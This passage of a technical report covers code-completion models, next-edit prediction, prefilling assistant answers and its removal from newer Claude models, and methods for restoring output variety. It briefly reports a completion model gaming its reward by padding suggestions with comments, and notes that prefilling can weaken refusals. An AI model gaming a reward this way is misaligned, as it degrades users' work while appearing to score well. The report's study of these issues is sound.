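The second step also has to be quick. One of Mellum's methods compares the code around the cursor with chunks of nearby files. It scores each chunk by dividing the number of distinct tokens the two share by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. If the code around the cursor has eight distinct tokens, a chunk has six, and they share four, the score is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The highest-scoring chunks go into the prompt. This method is cruder than comparing meanings, but it takes very little computation.

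Many systems also decide whether to show a suggestion at all. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) cites a 2022 analysis of Copilot, which found that it used a small separate model to decide this. The model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15%.

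### Suggestions that don't fit

Stopping in the right place is difficult. Suppose a model fills the gap in `oil_left` correctly but also writes `litres -= used`, which already comes after the gap. The function now subtracts the oil twice. With 100 litres, ten nights and 3 litres a night, it returns 40 instead of 70, with no error message.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists this kind of overrun among the typical faults of chat models, which also repeat code from before the cursor or insert text in the wrong place. They often complete half-typed words incorrectly too. In GitHub's example, the programmer had typed `dat` and the model completed it as `dataet` instead of `dataset`.

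A writer can fix a rambling continuation by cutting it back to the last good sentence. Bavarian and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for infilling, because a shortened middle doesn't connect to the text after it. If the model reaches its token limit without producing the stop token, the suggestion is usually useless.

Base models also have trouble stopping. According to JetBrains (2025), Mellum's base model failed to stop at the right point because it was pretrained to fill gaps cut at random from files, whereas programmers tend to fill in whole units, such as the body of a loop. Its suggestions averaged about 16 lines, and fine-tuning on more natural gaps cut this to seven or eight.

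### Base models and assistants on the same gaps

*Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared base and assistant versions of two families of code models. The table shows the percentage of gaps that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder models filled correctly on each benchmark. In HumanEval, the gaps are single lines in short Python functions. In SAFIM, they are blocks, conditions and calls to software libraries in programs in four languages. In ClassEval, they are single lines in larger Python classes, and the model's answer must match the removed line exactly.

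| Parameters | HumanEval, base | HumanEval, assistant | SAFIM, base | SAFIM, assistant | ClassEval, base | ClassEval, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 43.4 | 61.9 | 39.6 | 40.2 | 74.9 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion | 71.0 | 61.9 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.9 | 74.9 |
| 14 billion | 73.3 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 55.3 | 82.5 | 78.8 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 70.3 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The base model did better in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Chang and colleagues suspect that the smallest assistant had memorised some HumanEval answers, but they can't check because the training data isn't public. On SAFIM, the largest and most varied of the three tests, the base models' lead grew with model size.

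DeepSeek-Coder's assistants did far worse on SAFIM. The version with 33 billion parameters filled 11% of the gaps, while its base model filled 64%. The paper's HumanEval figures for DeepSeek are not usable because they contradict each other. The main results put the two smaller assistants far behind their base models, but a count of individual problems puts them ahead.

The assistants did better when the missing code came at the end and a comment described what it should do. All four Qwen assistants beat their base models on both tests of this kind. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks use many software libraries, the 32-billion-parameter assistant solved 59.9% of the tasks, compared with 54.6% for its base model. Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at using descriptions in English and worse at using the surrounding code.

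Much of the damage to infilling comes from assistants writing extra or repeated code. Chang and colleagues read 50 failed answers from each of several models. On the HumanEval gaps, this problem accounted for 10% of failures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and 48% for its assistant version. For a DeepSeek model of similar size, the share rose from 42% in the base model to 94% in the assistant. Many of these assistants may have been able to supply the missing line but spoiled the answer by writing more.

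The setup also favoured the base models, because every model received the infilling markers from pretraining instead of a request in the chat format. A better prompt can help an assistant. *Copilot Arena* (2025), a project that tests code models inside an editor, found chat models "essentially unusable" for infilling at first. It then told them to start by repeating some of the code before the gap and end by repeating some of the code after it. Assistants are better at rewriting a passage than writing a fragment, and software can remove the repeated code. But the repetition takes time, and a completion system has to respond quickly.

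Further training helps more. *From Output to Evaluation* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5-Coder's assistants did badly at infilling without it. Fine-tuning on infilling examples roughly doubled the average scores of the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the tuned assistants scored slightly higher than base models given the same training. *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) cites several other studies in which assistants did worse than base models at completion, and proposes training models to fill gaps and follow instructions together.

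A model can learn to follow instructions and keep most of its infilling ability. Chang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 185,000 public examples of coding requests, and its average infilling score in the second half of training was only about 2% below the base model's. On HumanEval it finished at 70.1%, while Alibaba's own assistant scored 61.9%. This was a small training run, so it can't show which part of Alibaba's much longer training caused the loss.

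### What completion products are built on

A developer can also train a base model for the editor without turning it into a chat assistant. Most of the products whose training their makers describe fit this pattern:

| System | Starting model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, base versions | Own pretraining on about 5.5 trillion tokens | None |
| Mellum, base version | Own pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens | None |
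| Mellum, completion versions | Mellum's base version | SFT on realistic gaps, then DPO |
| Zeta 2, in the Zed editor | Seed-Coder-8B-Base, from ByteDance | SFT on edits predicted by Claude Sonnet |
| GitHub Copilot, completion | Not named | More code, SFT on infilling, reinforcement learning |
| GitHub Copilot, next edit | Not named | SFT on recorded editing sessions, reinforcement learning |
| Cursor Tab | Not named | Reinforcement learning on users' choices |

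Only the models in the first two rows are pure predictors. Fill-in-the-middle training doesn't change that, because it only reorders the text. Mellum after SFT is still close to a base model, because it predicts code that people wrote, in gaps chosen to resemble real ones. Zeta 2 is further from a base model. Zed Industries' *zeta-2* confirms that it began as one, but it was then trained to reproduce an assistant's output.

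Cursor Tab is the only system in the table whose developers describe rewarding it directly for suggestions that users accept. GitHub rewards its completion model for qualities such as valid syntax and relevance, then uses acceptance rates, among other measures, to decide which version to release.

It is less clear whether Codestral, Mistral's code model with 22 billion parameters, is a base model. Pavlichenko and colleagues describe it as an open-weight model with built-in infilling and a dedicated service for editors. Built-in infilling doesn't settle the question, because a developer can keep infilling examples in post-training. Pavlichenko and colleagues also say they built Mellum partly because Codestral's licence restricts commercial use.

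Mellum offers the best view of what the further training adds, because JetBrains published the model after each stage. For DPO, the researchers sampled several completions of the same gap, had a model judge them, and trained Mellum towards the good ones. They wanted to discourage long-winded code and useless placeholders. These are the results for the versions trained on all languages:

| Test | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
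|---|---|---|---|
| JetComplete, matching lines | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| JetComplete, exact matches | 17.6% | 30.4% | 42.7% |
| HumanEval infilling | 45.8% | 55.9% | 53.8% |
| SAFIM | 49.6% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| RepoBench, exact next line | 27.5% | 28.5% | 24.4% |

JetComplete is JetBrains' own test. Its first measure is the share of suggested lines that resemble the real code, counted from the top until the first mismatch. On multi-line suggestions, this measure agreed with people's ratings of usefulness much better than exact matching did.

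Each stage brought a large gain on JetComplete, but DPO lowered the scores on all three public tests. JetBrains used the same software to make the gaps in JetComplete and to prepare the SFT examples, so the test favours models trained on those examples. The public tests have a different bias. RepoBench, for instance, counts only the first line of a suggestion, so a model's score doesn't drop if it fails to stop.

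Failure to stop in time may also explain why larger base models did worse on JetComplete. The Qwen base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored 0.29, 0.27 and 0.19. Pavlichenko and colleagues suggest that the larger models write longer completions that run past the end of the block. In an editor, a base model usually completes code better than a general assistant of the same size, but a model post-trained for the task can beat both.

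### Predicting the next edit

Completion only adds text at the cursor. A programmer who renames a variable also has to change every line that uses it, and newer systems try to predict such edits. Zeta, for example, receives the code around the cursor and a history of recent changes, then rewrites part of that code, so it can delete and replace text as well as add it.

A base model gets little practice at predicting a programmer's next edit, because a finished file doesn't show the order in which someone wrote it. GitHub first tried to train a next-edit model on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. The model rarely changed unfinished code and often suggested nothing, so it performed worse than a language model with no special training. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they worked. Training on a small, carefully chosen set of these sessions gave better results than training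 on a larger, less selective set.

Zed had a similar problem with finished changes from public projects, because they lack the typing errors and second thoughts of real work. It now collects snapshots of work in progress from users who agree to share them. It gave Claude Sonnet about 100,000 of these snapshots and trained Zeta 2 on Sonnet's predictions rather than on what the users wrote next.

That introduced behavior typical of a chat assistant. Sonnet tended to tidy the whole passage, so when a programmer had typed only the first few letters of a word, it deleted them as a mistake, and Zeta learned to do the same. Zed had to rewrite its instructions to Sonnet and supply a more detailed history of recent changes so that the model would treat the latest keystrokes as intentional.

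GitHub tested leading models for next-edit suggestions and found that the large ones predicted edits accurately but too slowly, while the small, fast ones weren't good enough. The case for specialised models therefore depends partly on speed, and would weaken if large assistants became fast enough to answer on every keystroke.

A next-edit model also has to know when to suggest nothing. A base model always has a next token, so it needs a separate rule for staying silent. Cursor builds the rule into its reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

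```
0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25
```

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance earns −0.15. The model maximizes its reward by making suggestions only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

Cursor releases an updated model to its users, records which suggestions they accept and trains on the results, in rounds of 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of opportunities, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but were interrupted less often. One of GitHub's updates to its next-edit model had almost the same effect, with 19% fewer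 suggestions and a 23% higher acceptance rate.

Training with rewards can also produce unwanted behaviour. An early version of GitHub's completion model learned to pad its suggestions with comments because the reward favoured longer suggestions, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

### Coding agents and the place of completion

A completion system works only while someone is typing, whereas a coding agent is an assistant that carries out a task by editing files and running programs. InfoQ (2026) reports that in March 2025, Cursor had 2.5 times as many Tab completion users as agent users, but by April 2026, agent users outnumbered Tab users two to one. Agents also wrote 35% of the code changes that Cursor's own engineers merged.

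This agrees with Gwern Branwen's economic argument that tools give way to agents, since completion needs a person's approval for every few lines and an agent doesn't. But the figures are ratios, so they don't show whether fewer people use completion than before or whether agents mainly attracted new users. They also come from a company that was introducing an interface built around agents, and its customers probably adopt new tools early. GitHub still called completion the most widely used part of Copilot when it announced its latest custom completion model.

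JetBrains has also broadened its plans. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to Mellum with 12 billion parameters that holds conversations, calls tools and carries out long programming tasks. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Goes Open Source* (2026) promotes it for answering questions, directing requests to other models and handling parts of an agent's work. The new model can still fill gaps. To train this ability, its developers rearranged half the documents in the first phase of pretraining, a tenth in the second and half the source code in the third. They also released a base version, but its pretraining data included examples written for SFT, so it isn't strictly a pure predictor.

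Completion remains in use where speed or privacy matters. JetBrains still offers Mellum to companies that want code completion on their own machines, including on networks with no internet connection. Zed released Zeta 2 in March 2026 and has since replaced it with a version that rewrites less code at a time. According to Zed, the average output fell from about 270 tokens to 90, and the median response time fell from 189 to 136 milliseconds.

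## Prefilling: writing the start of an assistant's answer

Someone who has only an assistant can still use it partly like a base model by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the assistant's answer and letting the model continue. Developers have used prefilling to set the output format, skip an introduction, keep a character's voice and continue a draft. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recommended it in 2025 but has not supported it in new models since February 2026.

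### Why the model continues the opening

A chat is also a document, with a label before each speaker's words. Anthropic's *Legacy API* describes an older interface for Claude, in which developers sent the conversation as one string with turns labelled "Human" and "Assistant". The last turn had to be the assistant's, and the model continued the string from where the answer should begin. If a developer typed a few words after the last label, the model continued from them.

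The newer interface builds the same kind of string from a list of messages. Anthropic explains that it stores nothing between requests, so developers send the full history each time. The model therefore sees only their record of what the assistant said. The list normally ends with a user message, but a prefill adds an unfinished assistant message after it, and the model continues that message.

Suppose a developer wants facts about a lighthouse in JSON, a data format that programs can read. The request contains two messages:

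1. The user message gives a description of the Skerry Point light and asks for its name, height and year of construction as a JSON object.
2. The assistant message contains one character, the opening bracket `{`.

The model returns only the text that follows the bracket:

```
  "name": "Skerry Point",
  "height_metres": 31,
  "built": 1871
}
```

The developer's program then adds the bracket back to the start of the answer. In 2025 Anthropic published a similar example with a product description. Without the prefill, Claude wrote an introduction before the JSON and a list repeating the same details after it. With the bracket prefilled, it wrote only the rest of the object.

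### Formats, introductions, characters and drafts

Fixing the format also helps when a program reads token probabilities. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the question. If the assistant would normally begin with "The answer is", those letters are all unlikely as first tokens, and the most probable one may not be the answer the model would have given. A prefill can supply those words so that the letter comes next. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) tested this on several open models. Gemma 2 9B improved most, by an average of 25.9 percentage points, and prefilling consistently worked better than adding instructions to the prompt. Prefilling doesn't change what the model knows, so the gain came from reading its answer more accurately.

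Prefilling also removes introductions. If the answer already begins with "Here is the requested summary:", the model is unlikely to introduce the summary again. Anthropic's *Increase output consistency* recommended prefilling both to skip introductions and to enforce a structure.

For role-play, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* suggested starting the answer with the character's name in square brackets. Like a speaker's name in a script, this makes that character's lines more likely to follow. In an example from the longer version of the guide, Claude has been playing Sherlock Holmes for 50 turns when a user shows it a muddy shoe. Without the prefill, Claude drops the role and begins by calling itself an AI assistant. With the name prefilled, it deduces that the shoe's owner is a doctor from Whitechapel, possibly a surgeon. But according to the guide, the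 second version also uses role prompting, which describes the character in a system message, so the example doesn't show how much the prefill contributed.

Continuing a draft is the use of prefilling closest to how people use a base model. A writer can ask for a short story, put the first page in the assistant's turn and stop in the middle of a sentence. The model continues from that point, and the writer can trim the continuation, edit it and send everything again. A loom can also work with an assistant by sending each branch back as an unfinished answer. Developers also used prefills to resume answers that a token limit or a lost connection had cut off.

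### What prefilling doesn't restore

A prefill changes the text the model reads but not its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The effect on its answers follows from the definition of conditional probability:

```
probability of the rest, given the opening =
    probability of the whole answer / probability of the opening
```

Sampling after a prefill therefore gives the same results as sampling complete answers and discarding those that begin differently, but it can take far fewer samples. If an assistant begins one story in a thousand with "Nobody", a writer would need about a thousand samples to get one such story without a prefill, but only one after typing the word.

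The formula also shows why prefilling can't undo diversity collapse. In the earlier example of preference training, the model gave answer A about 58 times as often as answer B. If both answers begin with the prefilled words, prefilling divides their probabilities by the same number, so A remains about 58 times as likely as B. Prefilling rules out answers that start differently, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the rest.

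A writer can get more variety by supplying many different openings, but most of the variety then comes from the writer. In an experiment by Peeperkorn and colleagues, assistants wrote less varied stories than base models did, even when each story had a different human-written opening. Karouzos and colleagues used a prefill to suppress a model's written reasoning, but this recovered little variety on most tasks.

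### Openings that don't suit the model

A prefill controls only the start of an answer, so the rest can still be bad. For example, if the prefill is an opening bracket, the model can close it immediately and produce valid but empty JSON. GitLab's *Consider Prefills in the Assistant Role if in Use*, a bug report about the company's chatbot, says that about 20% of the answers to questions about project issues were empty in this way. The report raises the possibility that prefills were the cause but doesn't establish it.

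Prefills can also clash with what the model would have written. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice as the first 25 or so words of the answer, as the reasoning before it, or as a complete earlier answer.

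Afterwards, they asked the model whether someone else had written any of its text. They also checked whether its final answer had moved away from the inserted view. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5 in the cases where it did one but not the other:

| Inserted text | Recognised it but kept to its view | Didn't recognise it but abandoned its view |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
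| Part of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| An earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

The first row shows ordinary prefills. Across the three kinds of prefill, the model recognised between 9% and 35% of the inserted texts as not its own, and it never disowned text it had written itself. It can therefore have both recognised the inserted text and abandoned that text's view in at most 7% of the prefilled answers. Adding the 12% in the table gives at most 19%, so an opening the model disagreed with still determined its choice about four times out of five.

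When the model did resist, it could contradict itself. In one sample, it follows the opening and praises blockbusters at length, then says it prefers indie games. Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly made models more likely to identify the text as foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly made them return to their usual answer. An opening's content therefore probably matters more than its style in keeping the model consistent with it. But these questions were about preferences, and a model may be more likely to continue a story it would not have started.

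Some of the models' apparent ability to recognize their own writing came from formatting. In longer tests with coding agents, the testing software had added hidden tags to some assistant messages, and removing the tags substantially changed how often models claimed the text as their own.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) likewise argues that post-trained models recognise and react to their own text. In one experiment, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B was told there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and had to look for signs of this, such as a sudden change of style. These findings limit how far a prefilled assistant can be compared with a base model. A base model takes an odd opening mainly as evidence that the document is odd, whereas an assistant may return to the answer it would otherwise have given.

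Prefilling can also weaken an assistant's refusals to give harmful answers, which makes it a safety concern.

### Withdrawal from Claude

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 without support for prefilled assistant messages, according to that day's *Claude Platform release notes*. Sonnet 4.6, released on 17 February, also lacked it. The restriction now applies to all Claude models from 4.6 on, including Haiku 5.5, released in October, and to Claude Mythos Preview.

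If a request to one of these models ends with an assistant message, the API returns error 400 (invalid request). The error text in Anthropic's documentation begins "This model does not support assistant message prefill" and includes the rule that a user message must come last. Developers can still include assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives one reason, which is that models have become intelligent enough and good enough at following instructions that most uses no longer need a prefill. That explains why many developers can manage without the feature, but not why the API had to reject it. The guide suggests these replacements:

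| Former use of prefilling | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|
| Fixing a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, or a request for the format with retries if it fails |
| Sorting text into categories | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the permitted labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction to answer directly, with software to remove any introduction that remains |
| Resuming an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks the model to continue |
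| Repeating reminders in a long chat | Reminders in user messages, or context supplied through tools |

Structured outputs fix a format more strictly than a prefill does. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the fields and the type of value each must contain, and the system constrains the whole answer to match it, whereas a prefilled opening bracket guarantees only one character. The schema doesn't ensure that the values are correct. Anthropic introduced structured outputs in beta in November 2025 and made them generally available on its own API on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6. They are also the simpler choice for sorting text on some newer models, such as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which no longer let developers force tool use.

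For continuing a draft, the replacement for prefilling is weaker. A model instructed to continue from a quoted sentence can repeat the sentence, start a new paragraph or comment on the draft first. With a prefill, the model can't start over, because its next token has to follow the last token of the prefilled text. Writers who use Claude as a co-author therefore lose more from the change than developers who only want valid JSON.

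The restriction also broke some software that had never used prefilling on purpose. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes Claude sessions that ran normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error. The user, who lost 130 credits with no useful output, suspected that the tool had ended the conversation with an assistant message. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix in the company's agent software, which now adds a user message whenever a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant message. This prevents the error, but the model then writes a new reply instead of continuing the old one.

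The models can still continue an unfinished answer. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company kept prefilling for an automated auditor, a model that tests Claude for bad behaviour. The company found the technique modestly useful for getting Claude to describe itself. The restriction is therefore in the public interface, so Anthropic could reverse it without retraining.

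### Where prefilling still works

Claude models older than 4.6 still accept prefills, but few remain. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026 and that Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027. After that, Haiku 4.5 will be the only model on Anthropic's own API that accepts them. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set separate retirement dates, so older models may last longer there. Newer Claude models don't accept prefills on other clouds either, since Agno met the same restriction on Bedrock and on Google's Vertex AI.

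Other companies offer more models that support prefilling. In a study published in June 2026, Wang and colleagues found 22 models on OpenRouter that did. Support can depend on the host as well as the model, because the host's software controls whether the assistant's turn stays open. A simple test is to end the prefill mid-sentence. If the reply finishes the sentence, prefilling works. A reply that starts over suggests that the host closed the turn and opened a new one.

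Open models give users the most control. Both llama.cpp's server and vLLM accept a plain string as well as a chat, so a user can write out the conversation with the model's turn markers and stop partway through the answer for the model to continue. The markers have to match those used in the model's training, or the model may treat them as ordinary text. This method needs no special prefill feature, and no provider can withdraw it from someone who already has the model files.

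## Getting varied output without a base model

People who use an assistant through an API can make its answers more varied only by changing the prompt or the sampling settings. Someone with the model's weights can also do so by training it further, and a developer can do so by changing the pretraining. The method that has come closest so far to a base model's variety starts during pretraining, so only developers can use it.

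### The limits of temperature

Raising the temperature works when the missing answers are only slightly too rare, but post-training can make them extremely rare. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. In some of their tests, the log probabilities of the two likeliest answers differed by 14, which makes the first about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. A temperature of 2, the highest the API allows, reduces that to about 1,100 times. Getting a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

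Higher temperatures also make nonsense more likely. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 99%. Ten other good words share 0.5%, and 5,000 words that make no sense at that point share the remaining 0.5%.

| Temperature | Usual word | Ten other good words | 5,000 bad words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 2 | 16% | 4% | 80% |

Most of the probability taken from the usual word goes to the bad words, because there are so many of them. A cutoff would solve the problem in this example, where every good word is likelier than every bad one. Real models don't rank words so neatly, as Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. For each possible next token they tested, they had the model finish the text and used a judge model to check whether the result made sense. In a story written by a Qwen3.5 model, good and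 bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking. A cutoff therefore lets in nonsense if it is loose and removes good alternatives if it is strict.

This affects every rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens and drops the rest, including top-p and min-p. The losses multiply over a passage. A cutoff that keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 20 points keeps only 12% of them over the whole passage. Larger models ranked tokens only slightly better. The problem persists in newer assistants. For example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

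### Verbalized sampling

Changing the prompt works better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed asking for several answers at once, each with its probability. A prompt of this kind could look like this:

```
Write five opening paragraphs for a story about a lighthouse keeper.
Give each one a probability between 0 and 1 that shows how likely you
would be to write it. Include only openings with a probability
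below 0.10.
```

The last sentence is optional. Zhang and colleagues found that a lower limit gave more varied answers. Asking for too many answers at once lowers quality, so they usually requested five at a time and repeated the request.

Zhang and colleagues trace the lack of variety partly to the people who judge answers for preference training. In a set of 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the one that a base model gave a higher probability. The researchers call this typicality bias, and it would create a slight but consistent preference that training then amplifies. If α is the strength of the bias and β the strength of the KL penalty, training raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β, as long as the answers are otherwise equally good. When α equals β, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely.

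Verbalized sampling relies on the assistant giving its most typical response to any request. If the user asks for one joke, that response is a particular joke, but if the user asks for a set of jokes with probabilities, it contains several different ones. For a story beginning "Without a goodbye", the ordinary prompt produced three versions in which a woman called Elara leaves her partner. Verbalized sampling produced stories about a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

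Thirty people per task rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list, while the probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. They may not help at all on short questions with many correct answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared prompts that let GPT-4o give up to 50 answers. Asking for a plain list covered 90% of the possible answers, and adding probabilities reduced this to 84%. With Llama 8B, the two prompts performed about equally well.

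Verbalized sampling also lowered writing quality somewhat, according to a judge model, but larger assistants lost less. Asking larger assistants to reason first, or to add more answers over several turns, raised their quality scores instead. Users can also combine the method with a higher temperature.

The more varied output was useful as training data. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions, and another model solved them. Small models scored 32.8% on average without training on this data. With training, they scored 30.6% when the questions came from ordinary prompts, 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. A developer with no base model can therefore get some of the benefit of base-then-refine pipelines such as BARE, although no one has compared the two directly.

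Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with a base model on poems. They measured variety as one minus the average similarity between poems. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 45.4%. After DPO, a Tulu assistant built from it scored 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the lost variety.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also found that prompting has limits. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants for several different stories in one conversation, without asking for probabilities. This increased variety but left it well below that of the base models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while for assistants the trend was mostly the reverse. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding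 that larger assistants gained more from verbalized sampling, since those assistants may have had more variety to recover.

### Using the stated probabilities

A list of answers with probabilities can also replace repeated sampling. If an assistant estimates that 70% of people would choose A and 30% would choose B, ordinary software can draw A and B at those rates. The assistant only has to estimate the distribution, not choose randomly.

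The distribution a model states can be very different from the one produced by sampling its answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B about travel destinations. Sampling one destination at a time gave a collapsed distribution at temperatures 0.2 and 1, while asking once for probabilities gave a much broader distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that stated distributions tended to be closer to human data than simulated ones on its nine tasks, which agrees with the survey results of Jang and colleagues.

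Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe simple distributions whose target percentages were stated in the prompt. The average error was only 0.03, compared with at least 0.43 for every method that sampled one answer at a time, but the model mostly had to repeat the percentages it was given. The surveys are better evidence because the model had to estimate the percentages itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stated probabilities reflect what models learn in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and averaged the probabilities it gave over ten trials. The averages closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. But US states are a short list of well-known names, so the result doesn't show that an assistant can describe the distribution of stories its base model would write, which would be far too large to list.

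### Changing the preference objective

Someone who can train a model can change the objective that narrows it. Slocum and colleagues call their version Soft Preference Learning. It splits the usual KL penalty into two parts and gives each its own weight:

```
average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy
```

Here α is the weight on variety, not the strength of typicality bias. Entropy is higher when the model spreads its probability over more answers, and cross-entropy is lower when the reference model considers those answers likely. Ordinary RLHF and DPO set α equal to β. In the earlier example, 60% of judges prefer answer A, the reference model gives A and B equally often, and β is 0.1. A's share after training depends on α:

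| α | A's share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 98% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 1 | 60% |

With α at 1, the model matches the judges' preferences, but the method also flattens differences that have nothing to do with those preferences. It therefore adds variety without restoring the reference model's distribution. If the judges were indifferent between A and B and the reference model gave A nine times as often, ordinary training would keep that ratio. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, A would be only about 1.25 times as likely.

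The method from Slocum and colleagues has an effect like raising the temperature for complete answers instead of single tokens. The best answers stay the most likely, which ordinary temperature doesn't guarantee. They trained a Mistral assistant with 7 billion parameters and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine pairings, and in six of the nine it also beat every cutoff rule they tried. In the doctor stories, the names and relatives became more varied, though one story moved confusingly from an unconscious sister to an estranged brother.

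Quality still fell when α was very high, but most of the output remained readable. On hard school maths problems, the method beat DPO by 10% with 128 attempts and matched DPO's result with only 84, but DPO did better on easy and medium problems. The experiments didn't include a pure base model. The "base" in the calibration results was a Mistral model that had already gone through SFT.

### Preserving variety from pretraining

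Springer and colleagues change the training data instead. Before each passage of pretraining text, they add short tags that describe its content:

```
TOPIC: isolation
LOCATION: Skerry Point
ACTION: arrival
The boat came on Thursday with flour, paraffin and the wrong man.
```

The model learns to predict both the tags and the text. During SFT, each answer comes with tags, but training ignores the model's errors on them, so the model learns to write a good answer for given tags with little pressure to change which tags it chooses. When it receives a request, it writes tags first and then an answer that fits them, and the user sees only the answer.

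The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch and had them write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled features such as the location, genre and main character's name. The scores are the average entropy of these labels, so a higher score means more varied stories.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
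| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Trained with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Trained with tags, but not writing them first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The method recovered 73%, 56% and 85% of the variety lost in ordinary SFT. The largest model's accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. Its stories were also more varied at a given level of judged quality.

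The full effect depends on having tags in pretraining. When the researchers added them only during SFT, the one-billion-parameter model scored 7.06, improving on ordinary SFT by less than half as much as it did with the full method. A user can't apply this method to an existing assistant, and the models tested were tiny by current standards. The researchers also stopped after SFT, so it's unknown whether the variety would survive preference training. The story scores may overstate the method's benefit, because the judge looked for some of the same features that the tags describe. However, the tagged models also generally did better on a separate measure based on meaning, across three sets of chat prompts.

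### Rewarding different answers

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a method called MoDA, which trains one model to play several numbered roles. The system message says only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, with no description of a personality. For each request:

1. The model writes one answer in each of six roles.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer against a threshold based on the starting model's own answers.
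3. An answer above the threshold earns a further reward for how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar other answer.
4. Penalties discourage tricks such as switching language or writing at excessive length.

Users include the role numbers when they want several answers and leave them out when they want one ordinary answer. The main experiments started from Qwen3-8B, tested with and without written reasoning. The table shows the average difference in meaning between answers on four sets of creative and scientific tasks. DivPO is a form of DPO that trains the model toward answers that are both good and rare. In the random-string method, the model is prompted to write a random string and use it to guide its answer.

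| Method | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.164 | 0.174 |
| Random-string prompt | not tested | 0.230 |
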